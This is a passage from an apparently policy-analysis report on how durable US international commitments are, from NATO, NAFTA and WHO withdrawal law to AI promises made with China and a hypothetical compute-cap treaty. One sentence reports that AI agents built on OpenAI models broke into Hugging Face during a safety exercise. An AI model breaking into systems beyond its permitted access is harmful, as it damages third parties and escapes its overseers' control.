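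History supports the president less than the 2020 opinion suggests. Congress shared these decisions in the nineteenth century. The executive branch also does not appear to have claimed publicly before 2020 that Congress was powerless to restrict a withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel had made that claim in memoranda of 1979 and 1988, but nobody tested it because Congress adopted neither of the proposals the office opposed. The 1979 memorandum concerned a proposal to require the Senate's approval before the president could end an arms control treaty. The office thought this requirement would be unconstitutional whether the Senate attached it to the treaty or Congress passed it as a law.

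### The law on leaving NATO

In December 2023 Congress went further and forbade presidents to leave the North Atlantic Treaty, or to suspend American participation in it, without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress allowing it. The provision, section 1250A of the defence act for fiscal year 2024, also bars the use of federal money for an unapproved withdrawal and requires the president to notify the foreign affairs committees at least 180 days before acting. It appears to be the first American statute to prohibit a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally.

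Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, sponsored the provision. Senators adopted an early version in July 2023 by 65 votes to 28, according to Marine Corps Times' *With eyes on Trump Senate votes to make NATO withdrawal harder* (2023). The Senate later passed the whole defence act by 87 to 13, and the House by 310 to 118 (The Washington Times, 2023). According to Lawfare, the drafters wanted to give Congress the strongest possible position in court. They used four verbs ("suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw") because each is a legal term for a different way of getting out of a treaty.

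Trump came close to testing the law in 2026. Angry that European allies would not help reopen the Strait of Hormuz during the war with Iran, he said on April 1 that he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO. He had claimed in March that he could do so without Congress. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, disagreed in an interview quoted in Newsmax's *Thune Pushes Back on Trump's NATO Withdrawal Claim* (2026): "I don't think you can make that kind of a decision unilaterally". Senators Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, promised that Congress would not allow an exit, according to Military Times' *Bipartisan group of senators vow to keep US in NATO* (2026).

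Trump did not announce a withdrawal that spring. The law may have helped prevent one, since it gave Republican senators a reason to oppose him without having to defend the allies' conduct. But Congress had passed the law because NATO had strong support in both parties, and that support would have made leaving politically dangerous even without it.

### Who could sue and what a court could order

If a president did give notice, a challenger would have to persuade a court to hear the case. In *Goldwater v. Carter*, four justices treated leaving a treaty as a political question, but no statute forbade that withdrawal. In 2012, at an earlier stage of the Jerusalem passport dispute, the Supreme Court held that judges can decide whether a statute unconstitutionally limits the president's powers. A suit under section 1250A would raise a similar issue, so it would be more likely to be heard than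 Goldwater's.

Standing would be harder to establish. Individual members of Congress usually cannot sue over an injury to Congress as an institution. A chamber that formally authorised a lawsuit could argue that the president had nullified its right to vote on the withdrawal. The version the Senate passed in July 2023 created a process for authorising such a suit, but the final law left it out, so a chamber would have to authorise one after the president acted. A president whose party controlled both chambers might face no suit. The New Republic's *Trump Threatens to Leave NATO* predicted that Republicans would avoid challenging Trump in court.

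Private plaintiffs might use other federal statutes, which simplify some military sales and purchases involving NATO countries and provide special visas for NATO staff. A company or visa holder who lost those advantages could point to a specific injury, though a court might doubt that the injury was certain enough or that the withdrawal had caused it.

A judge who ruled on the merits could forbid the president to give notice of withdrawal. But the Congressional Research Service doubts that a court could make a president honour the treaty's mutual defence clause, and the president commands the armed forces. The United States could formally remain in NATO while its allies stopped expecting its help. In 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declined to say that the United States would defend an ally under attack. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that "if you create daily doubt about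 your commitment, you hollow it out".

On September 24, 2026, Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced another bill in the House, the NATO Shield Act. Raufoglu (2026) reports in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* that the bill would require a president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal and explain the legal basis for it. Any step towards leaving would end after 30 days unless Congress approved, so the president would have to win a vote. The executive branch would presumably make the same constitutional objection to this bill.

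### Leaving an agreement that both houses approved

Hathaway expected congressional-executive agreements to be harder to leave than treaties, because both houses approve them by statute and a president can't repeal a statute alone. Trump made this a practical question in his first term by threatening to leave the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The agreement let any member withdraw on six months' notice but did not specify which American official could give that notice.

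The Office of Legal Counsel (2018) reasoned that a congressional-executive agreement consists of an international agreement and a statute, so a president who uses the agreement's exit clause ends the international obligation without repealing the statute. The office concluded that Trump could leave NAFTA without further legislation because Congress had "imposed no limits on his authority to withdraw" (quoted in Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President’s Obligations Related to NAFTA*).

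Bradley (2018), in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements*, also argues that anyone who accepts that presidents can withdraw from treaties on their own has no good reason to treat congressional-executive agreements differently. Congress knows that presidents use exit clauses without asking its permission, and it has kept approving trade agreements that contain them.

Other scholars disagree. Joel Trachtman argued in *President Trump Cannot Terminate NAFTA without Congressional Approval* (2017) that the president needs Congress's consent to end trade agreements, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. In *Withdrawing from NAFTA* (2019), Peck also thought that a president acting alone would break American law, although the notice of withdrawal would be valid under international law. Harold Koh's mirror principle, set out in *Presidential Power to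 Terminate International Agreements*, would also require Congress to take part.

The question was never settled for NAFTA, because the three countries replaced it in 2020 with a new agreement that Congress approved. Bradley has the better argument where Congress has said nothing about exit, since by approving an agreement with a familiar withdrawal clause, Congress seems to accept that the president may use it. But Congress could state in the approving statute that only Congress may authorise withdrawal, and the president would then have to decide whether to sign it on those terms. The 2020 opinion suggests that a later president would still claim the right to disregard them.

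NAFTA's implementing act also shows how much depends on drafting. According to Public Citizen's *Presidential Authority to Terminate NAFTA Without Congressional Approval*, one clause cancelled Congress's approval and five important provisions of the act if the United States left NAFTA. Congress had in effect let a president end part of a statute by sending a letter, but it could have written the act so that those provisions would stay in force.

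### The conditions for leaving the World Health Organization

The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) has no withdrawal clause, so when Congress authorised American membership by joint resolution in 1948, it reserved a right to leave on one year's notice. Congress added that American financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". The WHO accepted the United States on these terms, and no other member has such a right.

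The notice period kept the United States in the WHO once, because it gave Biden time to revoke Trump's July 2020 notice. He did so on his first day in office, with more than five months still to run. The second time, Trump acted at the start of a term. He ordered the withdrawal on January 20, 2025, citing the WHO's handling of COVID-19 and its failure to reform, and the UN received the notice two days later. United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) gave January 22, 2026, as the date the withdrawal would take effect under the joint resolution. The administration waited out the year and declared the withdrawal complete on that day.

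The United States did not meet the payment condition, because it had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million. The State Department denied that the resolution made payment a condition of leaving, while the WHO said the exit was not complete until the money arrived, according to Health Policy Watch's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*. In its 2020 report *Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, the Congressional Research Service interpreted the text as requiring payment before a withdrawal could take effect. That is the more natural reading, since Congress attached the payment clause directly to the right to leave.

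Congress had also made the condition easier to ignore. It usually gives the executive branch a lump sum for international organisations, with no fixed amount for the WHO, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*. The administration could therefore stop paying without breaking a specific spending law. The WHO could declare the United States in arrears, but it had no practical way to collect the money or make American officials attend its meetings.

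Congress could read the WHO's constitution before it approved membership, so the WHO withdrawal is also an example of a president leaving an agreement that both houses had approved. It doesn't settle the argument about NAFTA, because the 1948 resolution expressly reserved a right to withdraw. The resolution gave that right to "the United States" without specifying who could use it.

### Duties that remain after an exit

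A statute that carries out a promise avoids most of these constitutional problems. In its opinion on Open Skies, the Office of Legal Counsel accepted that Congress can change a treaty's effect within the United States. It objected only to a law that controlled what the president told foreign governments. Congress can therefore require Americans to keep following an agreement's terms even after a president withdraws from it.

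When Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which committed the United States to supply the island with weapons for its defence. The act did not restore the promise to fight for Taiwan, but arms sales have continued under it for more than four decades.

Congress has gone furthest in carrying out a promise by statute in the case of the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Senate approved it in 1988 by 83 votes to none. In 1990 Congress wrote phase-out schedules into the Clean Air Act and provided that the stricter provision governs if the act and the protocol conflict. If a president withdrew from the protocol, it would still be illegal to make the banned refrigerants in the United States.

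Companies replaced many of those chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which do not damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs to the protocol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to restrict them under the 1990 law, but in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not let the agency make manufacturers replace HFCs if they had already switched to them. The United States therefore needed a new statute to enforce the amendment.

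Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, or AIM Act, in December 2020, before the Senate had voted on the Kigali Amendment. The act requires an 85 percent cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036, in the same steps that Kigali sets for most developed countries. Trump signed it as part of a large spending package, although his administration had never sent Kigali to the Senate. The Senate approved the amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than the two-thirds it needed. American companies already had to make the cuts, so joining added few new burdens at home.

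The AIM Act has held up fairly well since Trump returned to office. In 2025 the EPA proposed relaxing some deadlines it had set by regulation for new refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. It could not relax the overall cuts by regulation, because Congress had written the percentages and dates into the act. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Congress had unconstitutionally given the agency too much freedom in dividing production allowances among companies.

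The ozone laws may have survived as much because of business support as because of their legal form. American chemical companies had invested in substitutes and supported the AIM Act, which gave them a larger market. A statute that imposed similar costs without benefiting an industry might have faced a serious repeal effort.

Later decisions under a treaty also do not automatically change domestic law. In 2006 an appeals court refused to enforce limits on methyl bromide, a pesticide, that the Montreal Protocol's members had agreed at a meeting. The court treated those decisions as political commitments, not as American law. When an agreement relies on frequent technical updates, Congress must either amend the statute repeatedly or give an agency power to adopt the changes.

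The Chemical Weapons Convention shows the problem with leaving the statute until later. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998. Until then the government lacked the powers it needed to collect declarations from chemical companies and open their plants to inspectors. The act made it a federal crime to develop, possess or use chemical weapons. That ban does not depend on American membership, so it would stay in force if the United States withdrew. The inspection rules would then have little effect, since the convention's inspectors would have no reason to come.

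The implementing act also narrowed the promise. It lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and prohibits sending inspectors' samples abroad for analysis, although the convention contains no general right to do either. A statute may therefore make a promise to other governments more durable while also reducing what was promised.

### How a statute can fail

A new Congress can repeal any statute, but in most cases a repeal needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and then the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A treaty may need the approval of 67 senators, yet one president can withdraw from it. A regulatory statute usually needs about 60 senators both to pass and to repeal. This protection against repeal depends on the Senate keeping its 60-vote rule, which a majority can change.

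Congress can pass a budget law by simple majority, as it did in 2025 to cut the clean energy tax credits. Senate rules limit this procedure to provisions that mainly affect spending or revenue, so subsidies are easier to repeal than prohibitions. Repealing the AIM Act's limits on HFCs, for example, would be hard to justify as a budget measure.

A president can also withhold the money a law needs. In August 2025 Trump told Congress that he would not spend about $4.9 billion in foreign aid, including contributions to international organisations and peacekeeping. He acted so late in the fiscal year that most of the money would expire before Congress had to respond. On September 26 the Supreme Court let him keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit by aid groups continued. The majority thought the government would probably succeed in arguing that the groups could not sue under the laws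 they had used. The order was preliminary, but an agreement that depended on American money for inspectors could fail before the courts reached a final decision.

Congress often creates another way out by including a waiver in the law. Obama eased sanctions on Iran through waivers, and the chemical weapons act lets the president refuse inspections. A law without such a clause may be too rigid for a real emergency, but including one makes the law's effect depend on how a later president defines an emergency.

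### The TikTok law

A president can also decline to enforce a statute. The clearest recent case is the 2024 law on TikTok, the video app then controlled by the Chinese company ByteDance. The law did not carry out an international agreement, but it had about as much support in Congress as any promise is likely to get. The final package that included it passed the House 360 to 58 and the Senate 79 to 18, and Biden signed it in April 2024.

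The law gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025, to sell TikTok's American business. After that, app stores and internet hosts that distributed or supported the app would face penalties of up to $5,000 for each user. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the maximum penalty for one company could in theory reach $850 billion. The president could extend the deadline once, for up to 90 days, if he certified that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

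Trump took office the day after the deadline and told the attorney general not to enforce the law. He did not make the certification required for an extension.

| Date of Trump's order | Enforcement paused until |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | April 5, 2025 |
| April 4, 2025 | June 19, 2025 |
| June 19, 2025 | September 17, 2025 |
| September 16, 2025 | December 16, 2025 |
| September 25, 2025 | January 23, 2026 |

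Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American app stores, then restored it in February 2025 after the Justice Department assured them in writing that they would face no penalties. In letters that became public that July, Attorney General Pam Bondi told technology companies that they had not broken the law and that the department was giving up any claims against them. She reasoned that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's duties in national security and foreign affairs. Her reasoning went well beyond an ordinary decision to spend enforcement money elsewhere, because it treated the president's foreign affairs powers as a reason to set aside a statute that the Supreme Court had just upheld.

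On January 22, 2026, just over a year after the law's deadline, a new joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over TikTok's American operations. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the law's 20 percent limit. The venture was to license the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance, and some members of Congress questioned whether the deal complied with the law's ban on cooperating with ByteDance over the algorithm. The statute probably helped bring about the sale, since a later attorney general might have ignored Bondi's assurances and sought penalties. But for a year Trump decided when the deadline applied, and he then decided whether the deal satisfied the law.

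Trump could do this largely because only the attorney general could seek the penalties. Congress designed the ozone laws differently. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue companies that violate it, and sue the EPA for failing to perform a duty the law requires. The AIM Act adopts the same provisions. Plaintiffs must still show an injury, and they cannot force an agency to use powers that the law leaves to its discretion. But companies that obey the limits on HFCs, for example, have an obvious reason to sue competitors that don't, and can do so without the attorney general's permission.

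## American promises on AI from 2023 to 2026

No statute yet protects an American promise to other governments on AI. Between 2023 and 2026 the United States signed one binding convention, which it does not appear to have ratified, and its other main promises were political commitments. Some of those commitments may already have lapsed, but this is hard to establish because a president can drop one without notice.

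### Military AI and nuclear weapons

The State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and a revised version that November. More than 50 governments eventually endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses of military AI, and armed forces should test their systems and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The department described the declaration as non-binding guidelines. Its text uses "should" rather than "shall" and includes no inspections or exit procedure.

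The February text also called for human control over all actions critical to using nuclear weapons. The State Department left that passage out of the November version.

President Biden later obtained a similar promise from China. After he met Xi Jinping in Lima on November 16, 2024, both governments said the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither account defined human control. An officer who approves a launch because a computer has reported an incoming attack is formally in control, but may have no independent way to check the report.

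Congress put a related principle into law the next month. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision carries no penalty and does not restrict spending. A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have barred spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. The policy in the 2025 act will remain law even if a president abandons the understanding with Xi, but the president commands the forces that have to follow it.

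American support for wider declarations on military AI has been less steady. In September 2024 the United States endorsed a "blueprint for action" at a summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, it declined to join the 35 countries that endorsed the final document.

### Summit declarations and a European convention

Civilian summits followed a similar course. In November 2023 the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in Britain. They recognised that the most advanced AI models could cause catastrophic harm and resolved to cooperate on identifying the risks. The United States also joined the Seoul Declaration in May 2024, but in February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, it refused to sign the statement of the Paris summit. It endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February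 2026, although Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI there.

The refusal in Paris did not formally cancel the Bletchley or Seoul declarations, and they required so little that it is hard to say what would count as breaking them.

In 2026 the United States and China signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a meeting of G20 innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* interprets this as a sign of some common ground before their bilateral talks that September. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump still opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

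The one binding text is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the United States signed on September 5, 2024, the day it opened for signature. It requires its parties to adopt measures to protect human rights and democratic processes when public authorities use AI. The duties are general, and a government may exempt activities that protect its national security. A government may also either apply the convention's rules to private companies or address the risks from companies by other means.

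Signing the AI convention did not make the United States a party. The Biden administration left office without ratifying it, and nothing suggests that Trump's has taken it further. Under the Vienna Convention, a government that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. George W. Bush's administration did so in 2002, when it sent a short letter saying it would not join the treaty creating the International Criminal Court. If the United States did ratify the AI convention, it could still leave on about three months' notice, a shorter period than in the Paris Agreement or the INF Treaty.

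### The executive order of 2023

Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, Biden signed an executive order that was the main domestic support for what his officials promised there. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make companies tell the government when they trained very large AI models, with the threshold set at 10²⁶ computing operations. The companies also had to report how they protected the models from theft and what they found when they tested them for dangerous abilities. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule for regular reporting, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

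Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025, 448 days after it was signed. Three days later he told his officials to review everything the government had done under the order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy. That May, his administration also dropped a Biden rule on AI chip exports, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

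The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute it had set up after Biden's order, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. But any government that had counted on the reporting rules lost them without notice when Trump revoked the order, whereas the withdrawal from the Paris Agreement that he ordered the same day took a year.

Trump later turned to voluntary arrangements. On September 29, 2026, he and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce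 it. Because it is between companies and their own government, it also makes no commitment to other countries.

### The dialogue and incident channel with China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that no second round followed for more than two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials discussed AI again in September, during economic and trade consultations before Xi's state visit to Washington.

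After that visit, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed to. The table compares the wording quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House, September 25 | Chinese State Council, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| What the governments did | "established" it | agreed on its "establishment" |
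| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a communication channel | The same |

The two texts agree on everything important. The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI". Both texts are political commitments, since exchanging views and agreeing to set up a channel create no legal duty. Neither passage requires a government to warn the other about anything. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

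Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA he thought a likely trigger for using the channel was an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. These thresholds would produce very different numbers of warnings. In July 2026, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. A similar break-in at a Chinese site would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

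Triolo also said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. A voluntary accord is a weak substitute, because Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident that a company has not disclosed. He thought the channel could stay useful when relations were tense, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process".

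Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most detailed American account of the plan on November 10. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

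Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue session that both governments had scheduled for that month.

Trump told reporters on November 20 that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement was a sharp change from his position two months earlier. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September he had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes"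 and that he did not want to open up American AI work to China.

Bessent described the other result to CNBC the same day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. In one version, humans would be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" would start without a person. A drone that picked its own targets during an attack ordered by a general would break the first promise but not the second. Either version covers far more than the 2024 nuclear understanding, but both governments put that understanding in writing, while the evidence for this one is Bessent's answer in a television interview.

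The arrangement depends heavily on the two leaders. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029. His successor could end the dialogue without cancelling it, just as the talks begun under Biden ended when the two governments held no meetings after the first. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026.

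### What members of Congress have asked for

On September 23, 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen urged Trump to seek a formal agreement with China on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced AI, and to consider a mutual pause in development. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), their letter called for technical ways to check compliance and cited US-Soviet arms control agreements. The senators did not want Congress to wait for China before passing stronger safeguards at home. A group of House Democrats had written on September 18 to ask for a sustained dialogue on AI safety.

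Seventeen senators signed the letter, 50 short of the 67 votes a treaty needs, and none of them was a Republican. The letter is therefore evidence of interest in one party, not of bipartisan support. Senators who did not sign might still vote for a finished agreement, especially one negotiated by a Republican president. At the same time, the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to American AI chips and chipmaking equipment. A senator could support both policies, but China might demand access to chips in return for limits on its models.

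Neither house of Congress appears to have voted on an AI treaty or on a bill authorising the president to conclude one. The table lists the main international promises and, for comparison, the domestic measures closest to them.

| Promise or measure | Date | Form | Who can end it | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on military AI | February 2023, revised November 2023 | Political commitment | The president | No known withdrawal |
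| Executive order on AI | October 2023 | Domestic order | The president | Revoked January 2025 |
| Bletchley and Seoul declarations | November 2023 and May 2024 | Political commitments | The president | No known withdrawal |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed September 2024 | Binding treaty, for countries that ratify it | The president, by announcing that the United States will not join | Signed, with no known ratification |
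| Biden-Xi understanding on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Political commitment | The president | No known repudiation |
| Policy on AI and nuclear weapons in the defence act | December 2024 | Statute | Congress, by passing another statute | No known repeal |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Political commitment | The president | No known withdrawal |
| Carolina Principles | 2026 | Apparently a political commitment | The president | Signed by the United States and China |
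| US-China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Political commitment | The president | Agreed; a November session is unconfirmed |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary domestic pledge | Any company, for itself, or the president | Signed by six companies |
| "Joint guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | November 2026 | Political commitments, as American officials describe them | The president | Announced, with few details |

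## How long an AI agreement would last in each legal form

The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November 2026 have no published text, so nobody can say much about how long they would last. To compare the legal forms, suppose instead that the United States and China agree to cap the computing power that anyone in either country may use to train an AI model, and to let inspectors visit data centres to check. Researchers have drafted terms for agreements of this kind, including rules for leaving them.

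### Two proposals for leaving

The more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

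The MIRI draft has no end date. A country could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, the same test as in the INF Treaty. During those 12 months it would have to permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or hand control of them to the agreement's governing council. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the other members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or military strikes. Scher and colleagues say these conditions for leaving go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

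In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a similar cap agreed by China and the members of NATO, but recommends a much shorter commitment. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely relaxing the cap. If the governments could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

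Finke based the four-month notice period on how quickly a country can build a data centre. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a facility for them. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre allows 12 months, but one developer finished a frontier facility in about four. With a longer notice period, a member might still be waiting to leave when the outsider began training. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

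Finke's notice period is meant to let a member respond to an outsider, while the one from Scher and colleagues is meant to give the remaining members time to make sure that a departing country can't race ahead of them. A longer notice period would also let a new American president stop a predecessor's exit more often. With four months' notice, a president could complete an exit by giving notice in the first 44 months of a 48-month term. With 12 months' notice, the president would have to give it in the first 36.

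### The five forms compared

The table shows how the law described in earlier sections would apply to the same cap and inspections in each legal form, assuming the text requires either Finke's four months' notice or MIRI's 12 months'.

| Form | Votes needed | Who can end it | Time to exit | What still binds American developers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | None | The president | None | Nothing in the promise; any domestic order lasts until a president revokes it |
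| Sole executive agreement | None, if the president has the power to make it alone | The president | 4 or 12 months | Nothing in the agreement; any domestic order lasts until a president revokes it |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Usually the president, unless Congress reserves the decision and a court upholds that | 4 or 12 months | The cap, if Congress wrote it into the approving statute and did not tie it to membership |
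| Treaty alone | Two-thirds of the senators present | The president, on established practice | 4 or 12 months | Probably nothing |
| Treaty with implementing legislation | Two-thirds of the senators present, plus an ordinary statute | The president can end the treaty, but only Congress can repeal the statute | 4 or 12 months for the treaty; a repeal for the statute | The cap in the statute, until Congress repeals it or its own terms end it |

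A notice period in a political commitment would not legally delay an exit, as the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018) explains.

A president might not be able to use a sole executive agreement for this promise. Opponents could cite a 1961 statute that restricts how the executive may commit the country to limit its armaments, though it is unclear whether that law covers a cap on civilian AI models. The president would also need authority to stop private companies from training models and to make them admit Chinese inspectors. Biden's 2023 order is a poor precedent for a ban because it relied on an existing statute and only required companies to report.

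A treaty would also need a statute to enforce it. The MIRI draft requires each country to punish people who carry out prohibited research, but American courts have indicated that a treaty cannot create crimes by itself. The Senate could approve the treaty and the government could still be unable to enforce it, as happened with chemical weapons inspections for about 18 months.

The realistic binding choices for this agreement are therefore a congressional-executive agreement and a treaty with implementing legislation. Congress could approve a congressional-executive agreement and enact the cap in one bill, whereas a treaty would need both the Senate's consent and a separate statute, and opponents can block either.

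A statute that outlasted the agreement would be of limited help to China. American companies would still be under the cap, but Chinese inspectors would have lost their right to visit. China would have to rely on the American government to enforce the law, and the president might decline to enforce it. American companies would also complain that the law held them back while their Chinese competitors were free to train larger models.

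Congress would probably anticipate that complaint and provide for the cap to be suspended if China left the agreement or the president found that China had cheated. That would be sensible, but it would also let a president who disliked the cap lift it by making that finding. Congress could make that harder by requiring evidence from inspectors, or a vote in both houses, before the suspension took effect.

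A later president might want to rejoin an agreement the United States had left. The United States joined the International Labour Organization by congressional-executive agreement in 1934, left in 1977 and rejoined in 1980 on the president's decision alone, according to Brookings. If the AI agreement were only between the United States and China, China would also have to agree to the US return.

### Illustration one: an average agreement

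Nyarko's data offer one way to estimate how long the cap would last. His typical agreement seems to have a cumulative hazard over 30 years of 0.5 as an executive agreement and 0.15 as a treaty. If the hazard is the same every year, a third of it falls in the first ten years. The chance that the agreement is still in force after ten years is then

- exp(−0.5 × 10/30) = 85 percent for an executive agreement;
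- exp(−0.15 × 10/30) = 95 percent for a treaty.

On these figures, either form looks safe, but most of the agreements behind them never became an issue in a presidential campaign.

### Illustration two: a contested agreement

The second illustration uses invented probabilities. Two presidential elections follow the signing, and each has an even chance of changing the party in the White House. After a change of party, the new president leaves the agreement with probability 0.8 if their party strongly opposes it, and 0.3 if their party has come to accept it.

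With strong opposition, the chance of losing the agreement at each election is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent, so its chance of surviving both elections is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent. With the lower probability of leaving, its chance of surviving both is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 percent.

This calculation treats every change of party as equally likely to end an agreement, although a second change would return the signing party to power. If presidents from that party never withdraw, the chances of the agreement lasting rise only slightly, to 40 and 78 percent.

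The second model suits a contested agreement better because the danger is concentrated around changes of president. On January 20, 2025, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the Paris Agreement and the WHO and revoked Biden's order on AI. A year earlier, the White House had posed little danger to those promises. A constant hazard spreads the risk evenly over the years. The yearly hazard would have to be about 0.13, nearly eight times the rate for executive agreements in the first illustration, to bring survival down to 36 percent after eight years.

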